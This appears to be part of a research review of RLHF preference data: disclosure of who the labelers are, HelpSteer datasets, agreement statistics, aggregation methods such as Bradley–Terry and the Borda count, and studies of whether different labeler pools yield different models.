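| Model family | First relevant documentation | Later documentation, up to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Number of labelers, screening, demographics and full instructions | Nothing |
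| Anthropic's Claude | Recruitment, demographics and excerpts from the instructions | A general statement that outside platforms manage the workers |
| Meta's Llama | Several tests, possibly only for people who wrote example answers | Nothing |
| Google's Gemini | A statement that some projects consider diversity | Nothing |
| Google's Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

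Some companies disclose their labeling criteria but not who the labelers are. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 has a short paragraph on each of six criteria, including truthfulness and conciseness, but no information on the labelers. Of the five companies, only Anthropic has published preference data from these model families.

Companies that don't document their use of labelers may still use them. Chalkidis cites journalists' reports that companies outsource this work on a large scale, mainly to poorer countries, but the companies' documents don't acknowledge it. Chalkidis suggests that the documentation may be missing because companies shifted their focus to reasoning and other new abilities, had nothing new to report about human feedback, or replaced much of it with AI feedback. Commercial secrecy is another possible reason. The documents don't show which of these reasons matters most.

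Even good documentation is easy to misread. OpenAI collected preferences on about 41,000 prompts written by its customers, and hired labelers ranked the answers. Chalkidis wonders how customers without guidelines or training could have given these preferences, but OpenAI's table of dataset sizes lists only who wrote the prompts.

A guide therefore can't explain who labels data for a current commercial model, and criticizing it for that omission would be unfair. The guide should still warn readers that the best-known examples date from 2022 and may not resemble current practice.

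### HelpSteer as teaching material

Guides can use NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as a newer example. In his lecture, Lambert calls them the best examples of open human preference data. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 US-based labelers hired through Scale AI rated answers on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Every annotation went through at least two human reviews, and 37,120 samples remained after filtering. The paper's appendix contains the guidelines, with a definition of every rating level and worked examples.

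Separate ratings also change who makes the trade-offs. A labeler who compares two answers has to decide whether a more useful explanation outweighs a small error. If labelers score each attribute instead, the person training the model can make that decision and change it later without hiring labelers again. But the data then doesn't include the labelers' overall preference.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA added direct comparisons and asked labelers to explain their preferences. The researchers then used a language model to sort the reasons. About 90% mentioned qualities close to HelpSteer's attributes. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user, although earlier research had found that both strongly influence people's choices. The researchers attribute these low shares to their instruction to focus on the "substance" of responses.

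This is good evidence that instructions affect the reasons labelers give, but weaker evidence that they affect the choices. A labeler who has just read an instruction to judge substance is unlikely to write "I liked the formatting", even if the formatting decided the choice. A better test would give two groups the same pairs, show the instruction to only one group, and compare how often each group chose the better-formatted answer.

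*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends the series to more kinds of tasks and more languages. Guides such as Thinking Machines', which already offers this dataset, could do much more with the series with little extra work. For example, learners could read the guidelines in the first HelpSteer paper, rate ten answers themselves and compare their scores with the recorded ones. Where the scores differed, they could check the definitions to see whether they had misread a rule, or had understood it and disagreed.

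## Whether disagreement between labelers is error or information

A learner who compares ten ratings with NVIDIA's can look up the rule behind each difference. Research teams have thousands of split votes and usually can't, so most of them just report how often their labelers agreed. The best-known figures come from different tasks and don't all measure the same thing:

| Project | Task | Between whom | Agreement |
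|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Two summaries from one model | Labelers and researchers | 77% |
| Same project | Same summaries | Researchers | 73% |
| Same project | All training data | Labelers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT (2022) | Answers to customers' prompts | Labelers who made the training data | 72.6% |
| Same project | Answers to customers' prompts | A separate, unscreened group | 77.3% |
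| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) | Two chatbot replies | Crowdworkers and researchers | About 63% |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) | Two answers on a six-point scale | Labelers, after filtering | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

Agreement depends on the answers being compared as well as on the labelers. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest. Anthropic's 63% could therefore be due to similar replies as much as to careless crowdworkers. The summarization researchers also agreed with each other no more often than their labelers agreed with them, so no amount of training could have made the labelers match all of the researchers. At OpenAI, the unscreened labelers agreed with each other more often than those Ouyang and colleagues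 had selected partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments, although the two groups may have judged different comparisons.

Guides seldom repeat these figures. Lambert's chapter on preference data has none, and the 80% in Schmid's tutorial is about AI judges. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the 77% and the 72.6% in a passage on why researchers and labelers should agree. They contrast these figures with earlier work, probably because agreement there was so low. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a researcher and a labeler picking the best of four texts agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues treat disagreement as something that clearer instructions and closer contact can reduce.

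### How a dataset reaches a kappa of 0.89

The HelpSteer3 figure isn't comparable with the percentages. A weighted kappa penalizes large gaps on the scale much more than small ones. If one labeler finds A slightly better and another finds B slightly better, this counts as a small disagreement, even though they chose different answers. NVIDIA also filtered the judgments first:

1. Three to five labelers mark each pair from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better). If anyone rejects both answers, the researchers drop the pair.
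2. They keep the three marks that are closest together and delete the others.
3. If even those three are more than 2 points apart, they drop the pair.
4. They average the three marks and round the result. If it is 0, they leave the pair out of reward-model training.

Suppose five labelers give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The researchers would keep the first three marks and record −2, meaning that A is better. Two of the five labelers preferred B, one of them strongly, but the final label doesn't show this. If labelers could only mark A or B, at least three of any five would match, so the same rule would produce perfect agreement even if they chose at random. The graded scale weakens this effect, and pairs with only three labelers lose no marks in step 2.

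Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that agreement between labelers rose during an earlier NVIDIA project. The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its rules for difficult cases, kept only the three closest ratings and removed labelers who often disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after the team dropped the samples with the largest remaining disagreements, about 10% of them. NVIDIA and its vendor threw out about half of all annotations. These figures don't show how much of the increase came from clearer rules and how much came from removing labelers, ratings and samples.

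Wang and colleagues acknowledge that labelers can differ because of personal preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they write that a large disagreement may come from a subjective task or from a labeler missing something, but they deleted the pair in either case.

### What pooling loses

Even if a team keeps every vote, the fitted score gap doesn't show why labelers disagree, as with the two answers about Paris. If 60% of labels favor a short answer over a long one, the gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, whether each labeler picks the short answer 60% of the time or 60% of labelers always pick it and the rest never do.

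The agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases either, because two randomly chosen labelers agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time in both. To tell them apart, the team would have to ask the same labelers again. Labelers who waver would repeat their choice 52% of the time, while those with fixed preferences would always repeat it.

With three answers, pooling can also affect which one wins. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank the answers A, B, C, the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and everyone judges every pair:

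| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 |
| A against C | 60–40 |
| B against C | 100–0 |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C. But B wins 140 comparisons, A 120 and C 40, and the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, 0.31 above A. It therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A to B. If the reference model produced A and B equally often, the exact solution with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would produce B about 21 times as often as A.

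B leads only because labelers also compared C with the others. Without those comparisons, A would score higher than B. The lead also depends on how often each pair appears. If labelers compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A gets the top score. A team can therefore change the ranking by choosing which pairs labelers compare and how often, even if no labeler's preferences change.

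B could be a reasonable winner, because nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. The team may well want a compromise, but it should choose one deliberately, and it can't tell from a reward model's training log that there was a choice to make.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, the criterion they applied or a random error. With unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. In the example, that chance is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. The Borda count, a voting rule, produces the same order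 by giving a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

The Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If more than 20 of A's 60 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall below 120 wins and A would come first. Paid labelers rarely know enough about other people's votes to try this. Such misreporting is more plausible when a product learns from its users' ratings.

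Pooled comparisons also omit how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of 20 poorer students and annoys each of 80 richer ones by 1 point. Including it has a net benefit of 120 points, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

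Another of the paper's theorems shows that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context disturbs the value of every answer in the same random way. This condition fairly describes random slips, but not people with opposing tastes. Whether standard training gives the right ranking therefore depends on why the labelers disagree.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They used Anthropic's dataset, in which labelers judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harm. They estimated how much of the variation in scores the text itself explains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harm comparisons and only 0.53 for both together. The drop correctly shows that the mixed data lacks some relevant information, but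 careless labelers or opposing values could cause a similar drop.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) restates the Borda result and cites Dai and Fleisig's reservation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous variety of answers and changes as new data arrives. Real datasets also don't compare all pairs equally often, so the result describes a tendency more than an exact rule.

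### Evidence that disagreement is error

The researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. People seldom change their tastes in one conversation, so many of the initial disagreements probably arose because one person had missed something, such as a false detail. Some of the increase may also have come from colleagues deferring to each other.

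Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce almost exactly this increase, but so would sincere differences in preference. If everyone, including the researchers, independently picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three labelers matches a researcher on 78%. The arithmetic is the same if nobody makes mistakes and 83% of people sincerely prefer the same summary in each pair.

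*Safe RLHF* (2023) found that part of the disagreement came from asking crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety together. They agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they judged both at once, but on 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Separate questions are clearer, but like HelpSteer's separate ratings, they leave developers to decide how to trade one quality off against another, which may be what labelers really disagree about.

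Results from training on filtered data also give some support to the error explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, and it scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test for reward models. The same base model scored 73.9% after training on Anthropic's much larger dataset, and 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one labeler per answer. Such a strong result would be surprising if the filtering had mostly removed useful judgments. However, HelpSteer2's newer prompts and better answers may also have raised the score. RewardBench scores each question against a single correct choice, so it can't measure the loss of a reasonable minority view.

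In the summarization project, by contrast, leaving out labelers with low agreement didn't improve the reward model, and including labels that people had been unsure about was better than omitting them. This shows that deleting disagreement isn't a reliable way to improve a dataset, though it doesn't prove that those labels recorded valid differences, because a noisy label can still carry some information.

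### Evidence that labelers legitimately differ

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind MultiPref, which had four labelers per pair, and HelpSteer2, including the disputed samples that NVIDIA had removed. Both datasets had previously been published with only combined labels. Labelers preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The weighted kappas were 0.27 and 0.39, far below those of NVIDIA's filtered releases.

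The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. These were among the most common, and a pair could have several:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

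Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' errors. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers have 356 and 53 words, so people might sincerely disagree about which answer is better.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. Anyone reading a pair later can see that one answer is longer, but the labeler who chose it may have wanted more detail or may have missed a false claim in it, as the CS336 students did. The researchers also only partly agreed with each other on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

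Their experiments with reward models are more convincing. In theory, a divided vote should lead to a small gap between the two answers' scores. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every individual vote, then tested them on new pairs. Both kinds predicted similar gaps for divided pairs and for pairs on which labelers agreed. When the researchers used the gaps to pick out strongly divided pairs, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every vote therefore didn't teach these models to recognize divisive answers.

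A reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each answer did better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It was about as accurate as the standard models at predicting which answer labelers preferred. A team that used it to find divisive answers would still make many mistakes.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They recommend recruiting labelers the way survey researchers recruit respondents and publishing each person's choices. Where a system needs one decision, they suggest recording the dissenting views next to it, as courts do.

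The paper separates legitimate variation from errors such as misclicks and from ties, in which labelers are indifferent. An interface that forces a choice makes indifferent labelers look divided. A misclick has no value in itself, so a team that follows the principle must first find the errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this remains difficult and that labelers' written reasons only partly help. They present no new experiments, but publishing individual choices is good advice whatever the reason for the disagreement, because it lets other researchers investigate it. Zhang and colleagues could do their study only because the datasets' makers shared individual choices.

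### Several acceptable answers

Some disagreement may exist only because labelers have to pick one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Two labelers who accept both dates could still choose different ones, and the dataset would record a disagreement.

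The researchers therefore asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge each answer separately as acceptable or not and to explain their decisions. Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority approval. Chua and colleagues call the additional approved answers a "hidden consensus" that is lost when a team keeps only the winning answer.

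The 79% figure shows only that participants found most answers acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. Some of their written explanations give sensible local or cultural reasons, though, so they weren't simply guessing. The researchers also didn't train a reward model, and one that gave two approved answers similar scores would preserve much of what they say gets lost.

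The way they asked the question is more useful than the 79% figure. A team could ask labelers whether each answer is acceptable before asking which is better. It could then treat disagreement over two acceptable answers differently from disagreement in which each side finds the other's choice unacceptable.

### Evidence that some labelers have no preference

Majority votes and pluralistic methods both assume that a labeler has a preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion in which many people, when asked the same political questions again months later, answered almost at random. They looked for similar behavior in two datasets with ratings on 100-point scales.

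In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, one labeler scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical text at least 15 points apart:

- 25 appeared to involve no real preference, like the reply to "Hello".
- 14 looked like judgments formed on the spot. One labeler gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
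- 4 suggested confusion or inattention, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.
- 1 seemed to be a genuine but unsettled opinion.

These shares apply only to cases chosen because the labeler had been inconsistent, so they don't mean that most preference labels are meaningless. PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is, better shows how common the problem is. When a labeler rated two wordings of essentially the same request, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

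PluriHarms is also the source of the earlier finding that 18.6% of harm verdicts flipped when inconsistent labelers were removed. That figure depends heavily on the definition of "inconsistent". The researchers grouped prompts by theme and measured how much each labeler's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. They removed the half of the labelers with more variation. By this measure, rating a mild question about drugs 10 and a dangerous one 90 makes a labeler look less consistent, although both ratings may be carefully considered.

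An appendix describes simulations with panels of five labelers. The majority's verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the labelers, and on 11 when they came only from the other half. The more consistent half also gave higher harm ratings, so removing the others would probably produce a more cautious model, though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would be a better one.

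Their evidence also concerns ratings, while most RLHF uses comparisons. A labeler who can't decide what rating to give a greeting may still reliably prefer it to an insult. The researchers accept that people often have stable preferences between clearly different answers, but think the problem is more serious for unfamiliar or value-laden questions.

### Tests that distinguish the causes

Agreement rates alone can't settle why labelers differ, but two simple tests can narrow it down. The team can show labelers the same pair again later, and it can point out a relevant fact and see who changes their mind. These are the results to expect:

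| Reason for the split | Same pair again later | After hearing a missed fact | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclick | Choice usually changes | Labeler corrects it | Collect more votes |
| Overlooked error | Choice usually stays | Labeler switches | Allow more time or hire experts |
| Different preference | Choice stays | Choice stays | Keep both views in the data |
| No preference | Choice changes about half the time | No consistent effect | Allow ties or drop the pair |
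| Different understanding of the instructions | Choice stays | Choice stays | Ask labelers what the terms mean, then rewrite |

The problem in the last row is the easiest to miss because two labelers can pass every consistency check even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find such differences. For judgments formed on the spot, they suggest rewording a question without changing its meaning and varying the order of the items.

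Retesting labelers is fairly cheap. One recommendation is to repeat 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. In the accompanying example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If labelers repeat their choice on 80% of the retested pairs, a rough estimate is that they had a settled preference on 60% of pairs and guessed on the other 40%, matching their first choice by chance half the time.

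The estimate is much less precise for one person. With 20 repeated pairs, a labeler who repeats 80% of their choices over the long run could easily repeat anywhere from 13 to 19. A team should therefore use the retest to find unreliable kinds of questions before using it to dismiss people.

The guides offer little help in telling error from information. None of the quality checks in Zhao's lecture or Bista's textbook involves a labeler judging the same pair twice. Zhao and Lambert both ask when disagreement is useful, but neither gives a procedure for finding out. The "robust" loss in the TRL documentation assumes that some labels are wrong.

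A class exercise would be easy to add. A few weeks after Zhao's students vote on the two explanations of opportunity cost, they could vote again without hints, then a third time after reading how economists define the term.

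## Whether a different labeler pool produces a different model

If any group of careful labelers would produce much the same model, learners would miss little when a guide gives them a finished dataset. Guides that do discuss the choice of labelers often treat three claims as one: that groups of people label differently, that reward models trained on their labels differ, and that the chatbots people use behave differently as a result. Each claim could be true without the next, because a reward model may average out a difference between groups, and a company's other training may outweigh what the reward model learned.

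### Ratings from the United States and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on different groups' labels. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, a research recruitment site. Of these, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany. All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. Participants therefore saw much worse text than most commercial chatbots would produce.

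Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed in 85% of cases.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so it is a difference in odds, not in scores. The table shows roughly what the odds ratios would mean if 40% of the comparison group agreed with a description.

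| Description of the answer | Comparison group | Other group | Odds ratio | Share of the other group agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Women | Men | 0.82 | 35% |
| Emotionally aware | Liberals | Conservatives | 1.27 | 46% |
| Emotionally aware | White participants | Black participants | 1.44 | 49% |
| Sensitive and open | White participants | Black participants | 1.58 | 51% |
| Helpful | Aged 18–30 | Aged 51–60 | 0.59 | 28% |

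The paper's supplement lists 70 comparisons like these, and seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. The results for helpfulness and sensitivity in the last two rows remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but the difference between men and women on toxicity doesn't. Country had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, so a team that replaced American labelers with German ones might not have noticed a change.

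### Training on one group's labels

The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on labels from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. The researchers repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the results from 0 to 1.

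Models trained on women's labels scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on liberals' labels produced scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' labels produced scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity labels lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's labels.

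These differences were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people's labels, so another sample of men and women might give a different result. The researchers could have checked this by training on two random halves of the women's labels, but their experiments don't include that comparison. If models trained on the two halves also differed by about 0.03, gender would explain little of the original difference.

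Ali and colleagues describe the higher emotional awareness scores as improvements, which depends on how GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. However, conservative and Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware than other participants did, so they might also disagree with GPT-4o-mini's scores about which trained model is better, but the researchers didn't ask them.

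### Scales and averages

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the toxicity ratings:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Keep every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | −0.146 |
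| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. This difference of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between men's and women's labels, so a guide that covered demographics but not aggregation would leave out the larger effect in this experiment.

The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information. This is doubtful because averaging worked nearly as well, even though it also reduces the labelers' views to one number, as majority voting does. Majority voting probably did badly because three people choosing among five options often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The "majority" was then one person's rating, which would explain why majority voting and using a single rating had similar results.

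The amount of data also differed, because keeping every rating gives about three per answer, while requiring unanimity throws out most answers. The two-point scale also dropped all neutral ratings, which may explain some of the five-point scale's 22% advantage. These results are a good reason to avoid majority votes among three people on a five-point scale, but they don't show that minority views made the models safer.

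### When another group's labels predict better

Earlier research on content moderation found a less clear pattern. In *Whose Preferences? Differences in Fairness Preferences*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups of people, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. The researchers chose pairs that earlier labelers had disagreed about.

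Judgments differed by education and political affiliation. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education had ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats. Gender and race made no significant difference to participants' own opinions.

The researchers then combined the new labels with an older dataset and trained small language models on each group's labels. If each group had its own standard, a model trained on a group's labels should predict that group's labels best. The table gives accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

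| Labels to predict | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White labelers' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White labelers' | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

A group's own labels worked best in only two of the six cases. White labelers' data produced the better model for both White and non-White labelers, and younger people's data produced the better model for both age groups. This looks more like a difference in the quantity or consistency of the data than in values. Political affiliation made almost no difference to which model predicted best.

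However, the models were trained on labelers' guesses about what the average American would say, because the older dataset had few personal opinions. All the groups were trying to describe the same imaginary person, so their own standards had less effect on their answers. Models trained on personal opinions could therefore differ more.

Lerner and colleagues also combined the group models by an equally weighted vote. The vote predicted the labels of eight of nine broad groups better than a single model trained on all the labels. But combining several models often improves accuracy even when they are trained on random splits of the data, so equal representation may not explain the improvement.

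### Small differences on either side of half

The exact solution for DPO shows why group differences sometimes disappear in training. Take the two answers about Paris again, with a reference model that gives each equally often and a $\beta$ of 0.1. Each row trains one model on women's labels and another on men's:

| Women who prefer the longer answer | Men who prefer it | Women's model gives it | Men's model gives it |
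|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 98% | 88% |
| 52% | 48% | 69% | 31% |

With a gap of 5 points, both models give the longer answer nearly every time, while with a gap of 4 points, they usually give opposite answers. The average difference between two groups therefore doesn't predict how different their models will be. How often the groups fall on opposite sides of an even split matters more, but neither Ali and colleagues nor Lerner and colleagues report this.

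### Labelers the model predicts badly

Comparing groups can also hide differences between individuals. Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, measured how often a preference model is wrong about each labeler and applied statistics that economists use for income inequality. One is the Gini coefficient, which for $n$ labelers with error rates $E_u$ and an average of $\bar{E}$ is

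$$G = \frac{\sum_{u,v} |E_u - E_v|}{2n^2\bar{E}}$$

PickScore is a model that predicts which of two generated images a person will choose. Among people with more than 20 test choices, it was right 65% of the time on average, but its accuracy differed by 92 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted people. The standard deviation across people, which would be 0 if the model were equally accurate for everyone, was about 18 points. With so few choices per person, chance alone would produce at most about 11 points, which means much of the variation is real.

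The 92-point gap means that the model was right about the worst-predicted labeler at most 8% of the time. Unless the scoring counted ties as errors, this person's taste was close to the opposite of what the model had learned. Other badly predicted labelers may have been careless, since no model can predict random clicks more than half the time.

Training on pooled choices probably didn't create this inequality. A related general-purpose image model without this training had nearly the same gap and a slightly larger standard deviation, but its average accuracy was only 51%. By contrast, as a model that predicted joke ratings continued training, its average error fell while the Gini coefficient and the largest individual error rose.

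The Gini coefficient alone is weak evidence here because it can rise even when everyone benefits equally. If two labelers' error rates each fall by 10 percentage points, from 20% and 40% to 10% and 30%, the coefficient rises from 0.17 to 0.25. The increase in the largest error is better evidence that someone was worse off. None of these tests used chatbot answers, so they show how to look for poorly represented labelers in RLHF but not how many there are.

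### PRISM and Community Alignment

Gowaikar and colleagues couldn't apply their method to Anthropic's dataset because it doesn't record which labeler made each choice. Two newer datasets do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare the three:

| | Anthropic's dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
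| Labelers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Identifies individual labelers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelers per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM covers 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants came from the United States and Britain. Community Alignment, from Meta, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM to adapt two general reward models to seven countries, one country at a time. Ordinary training on a country's own labels raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1% for the older model, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% for the newer one, Tülu 3. With the older model, accuracy rose by 9 points for Mexico and fell by 2 for South Africa.

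Some of these gains may have come from training on PRISM's conversations, regardless of which country the labels came from. To separate this from the effect of country, the researchers would have to test whether a model trained on Mexican labels predicts Mexicans' preferences better than one trained on Canadian labels. Some countries also had just over 20 participants, and the researchers held out 15% of them for testing, so a country's result could depend on a few people.

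Zhang, Milli and colleagues identified a different reason why new labelers might not change a model. For example, someone grieving might want an answer that refers to their faith, or a secular one. If both answers on the screen are secular, religious labelers can't express a preference for the first kind, even if they make up the whole pool.

To test this, they took PRISM's prompts and had an AI judge choose answers according to one value at a time, such as tradition or individual self-expression. This imitates a labeler pool that agrees completely on that value. They then trained models on the choices using DPO and other methods:

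- With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained model only about half the time, as if by chance.
- With four answers that one model had written under an instruction to "represent diverse values", this rose to about 70–90%.

The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the success rates may be too high. But this can't explain the difference between the two sets of answers. Even an extreme change in the labelers had almost no effect until the answers differed enough for labelers to disagree about them. A team may therefore waste money recruiting a more representative pool if those labelers compare near-identical answers.

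Research on national models shows that suitable data can change a model's behavior. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained models for individual countries on pairs that AI models had written from people's answers to a values survey. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged these models' answers more typical of their country's values than baseline models' answers. But the prompts they saw came from the 36 on which automatic scores for the country and baseline models differed most, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary prompts.

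In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained five models, each for a different country, on the Community Alignment dataset. The models matched national survey results better than other methods did, by about 9% on average. The researchers also gave the models AI-written explanations of each choice in terms of personality and culture, so the labelers' choices alone may not account for the improvement.

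### Evidence about deployed models

Stanford's CS336 lecture on RLHF covers two older studies. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares nine language models' answers to US opinion survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback leaned more towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans than its models trained without it. This partly fits what OpenAI disclosed about InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and well educated. But OpenAI also chose the instructions, prompts and example answers, and any of these could have caused the shift.

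Later results make the labelers a less obvious explanation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models from several developers. People's values varied widely within every country, but all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression when answering in English. Similar labeler pools could have caused this, but so could similar training text or instructions. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi, so the language of the prompt can change the values a model expresses even when its labelers are the same.

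The other study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), examined what a single preference score measures. It found that overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors, and that people noticed fewer errors in answers with an assertive tone. It also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. If most people tend to miss errors in assertive answers, switching to a different group of labelers won't fix the problem.

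The evidence gets weaker with each step from the labelers to the product:

| Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups label differently | Ratings by 1,095 people in two countries, and judgments by 1,000 crowdworkers | Differences are often small and depend on the question | Strong |
| Models trained on their labels differ | Seven small models trained by Ali and colleagues, and the country reward models of Oh and colleagues | No comparison with random groups of labelers, and a group's own labels often don't predict it best | Moderate |
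| Deployed models behave differently because of their labelers | The opinions that Santurkar and colleagues measured in OpenAI's models | Nobody changed the labelers while keeping everything else the same | Weak |

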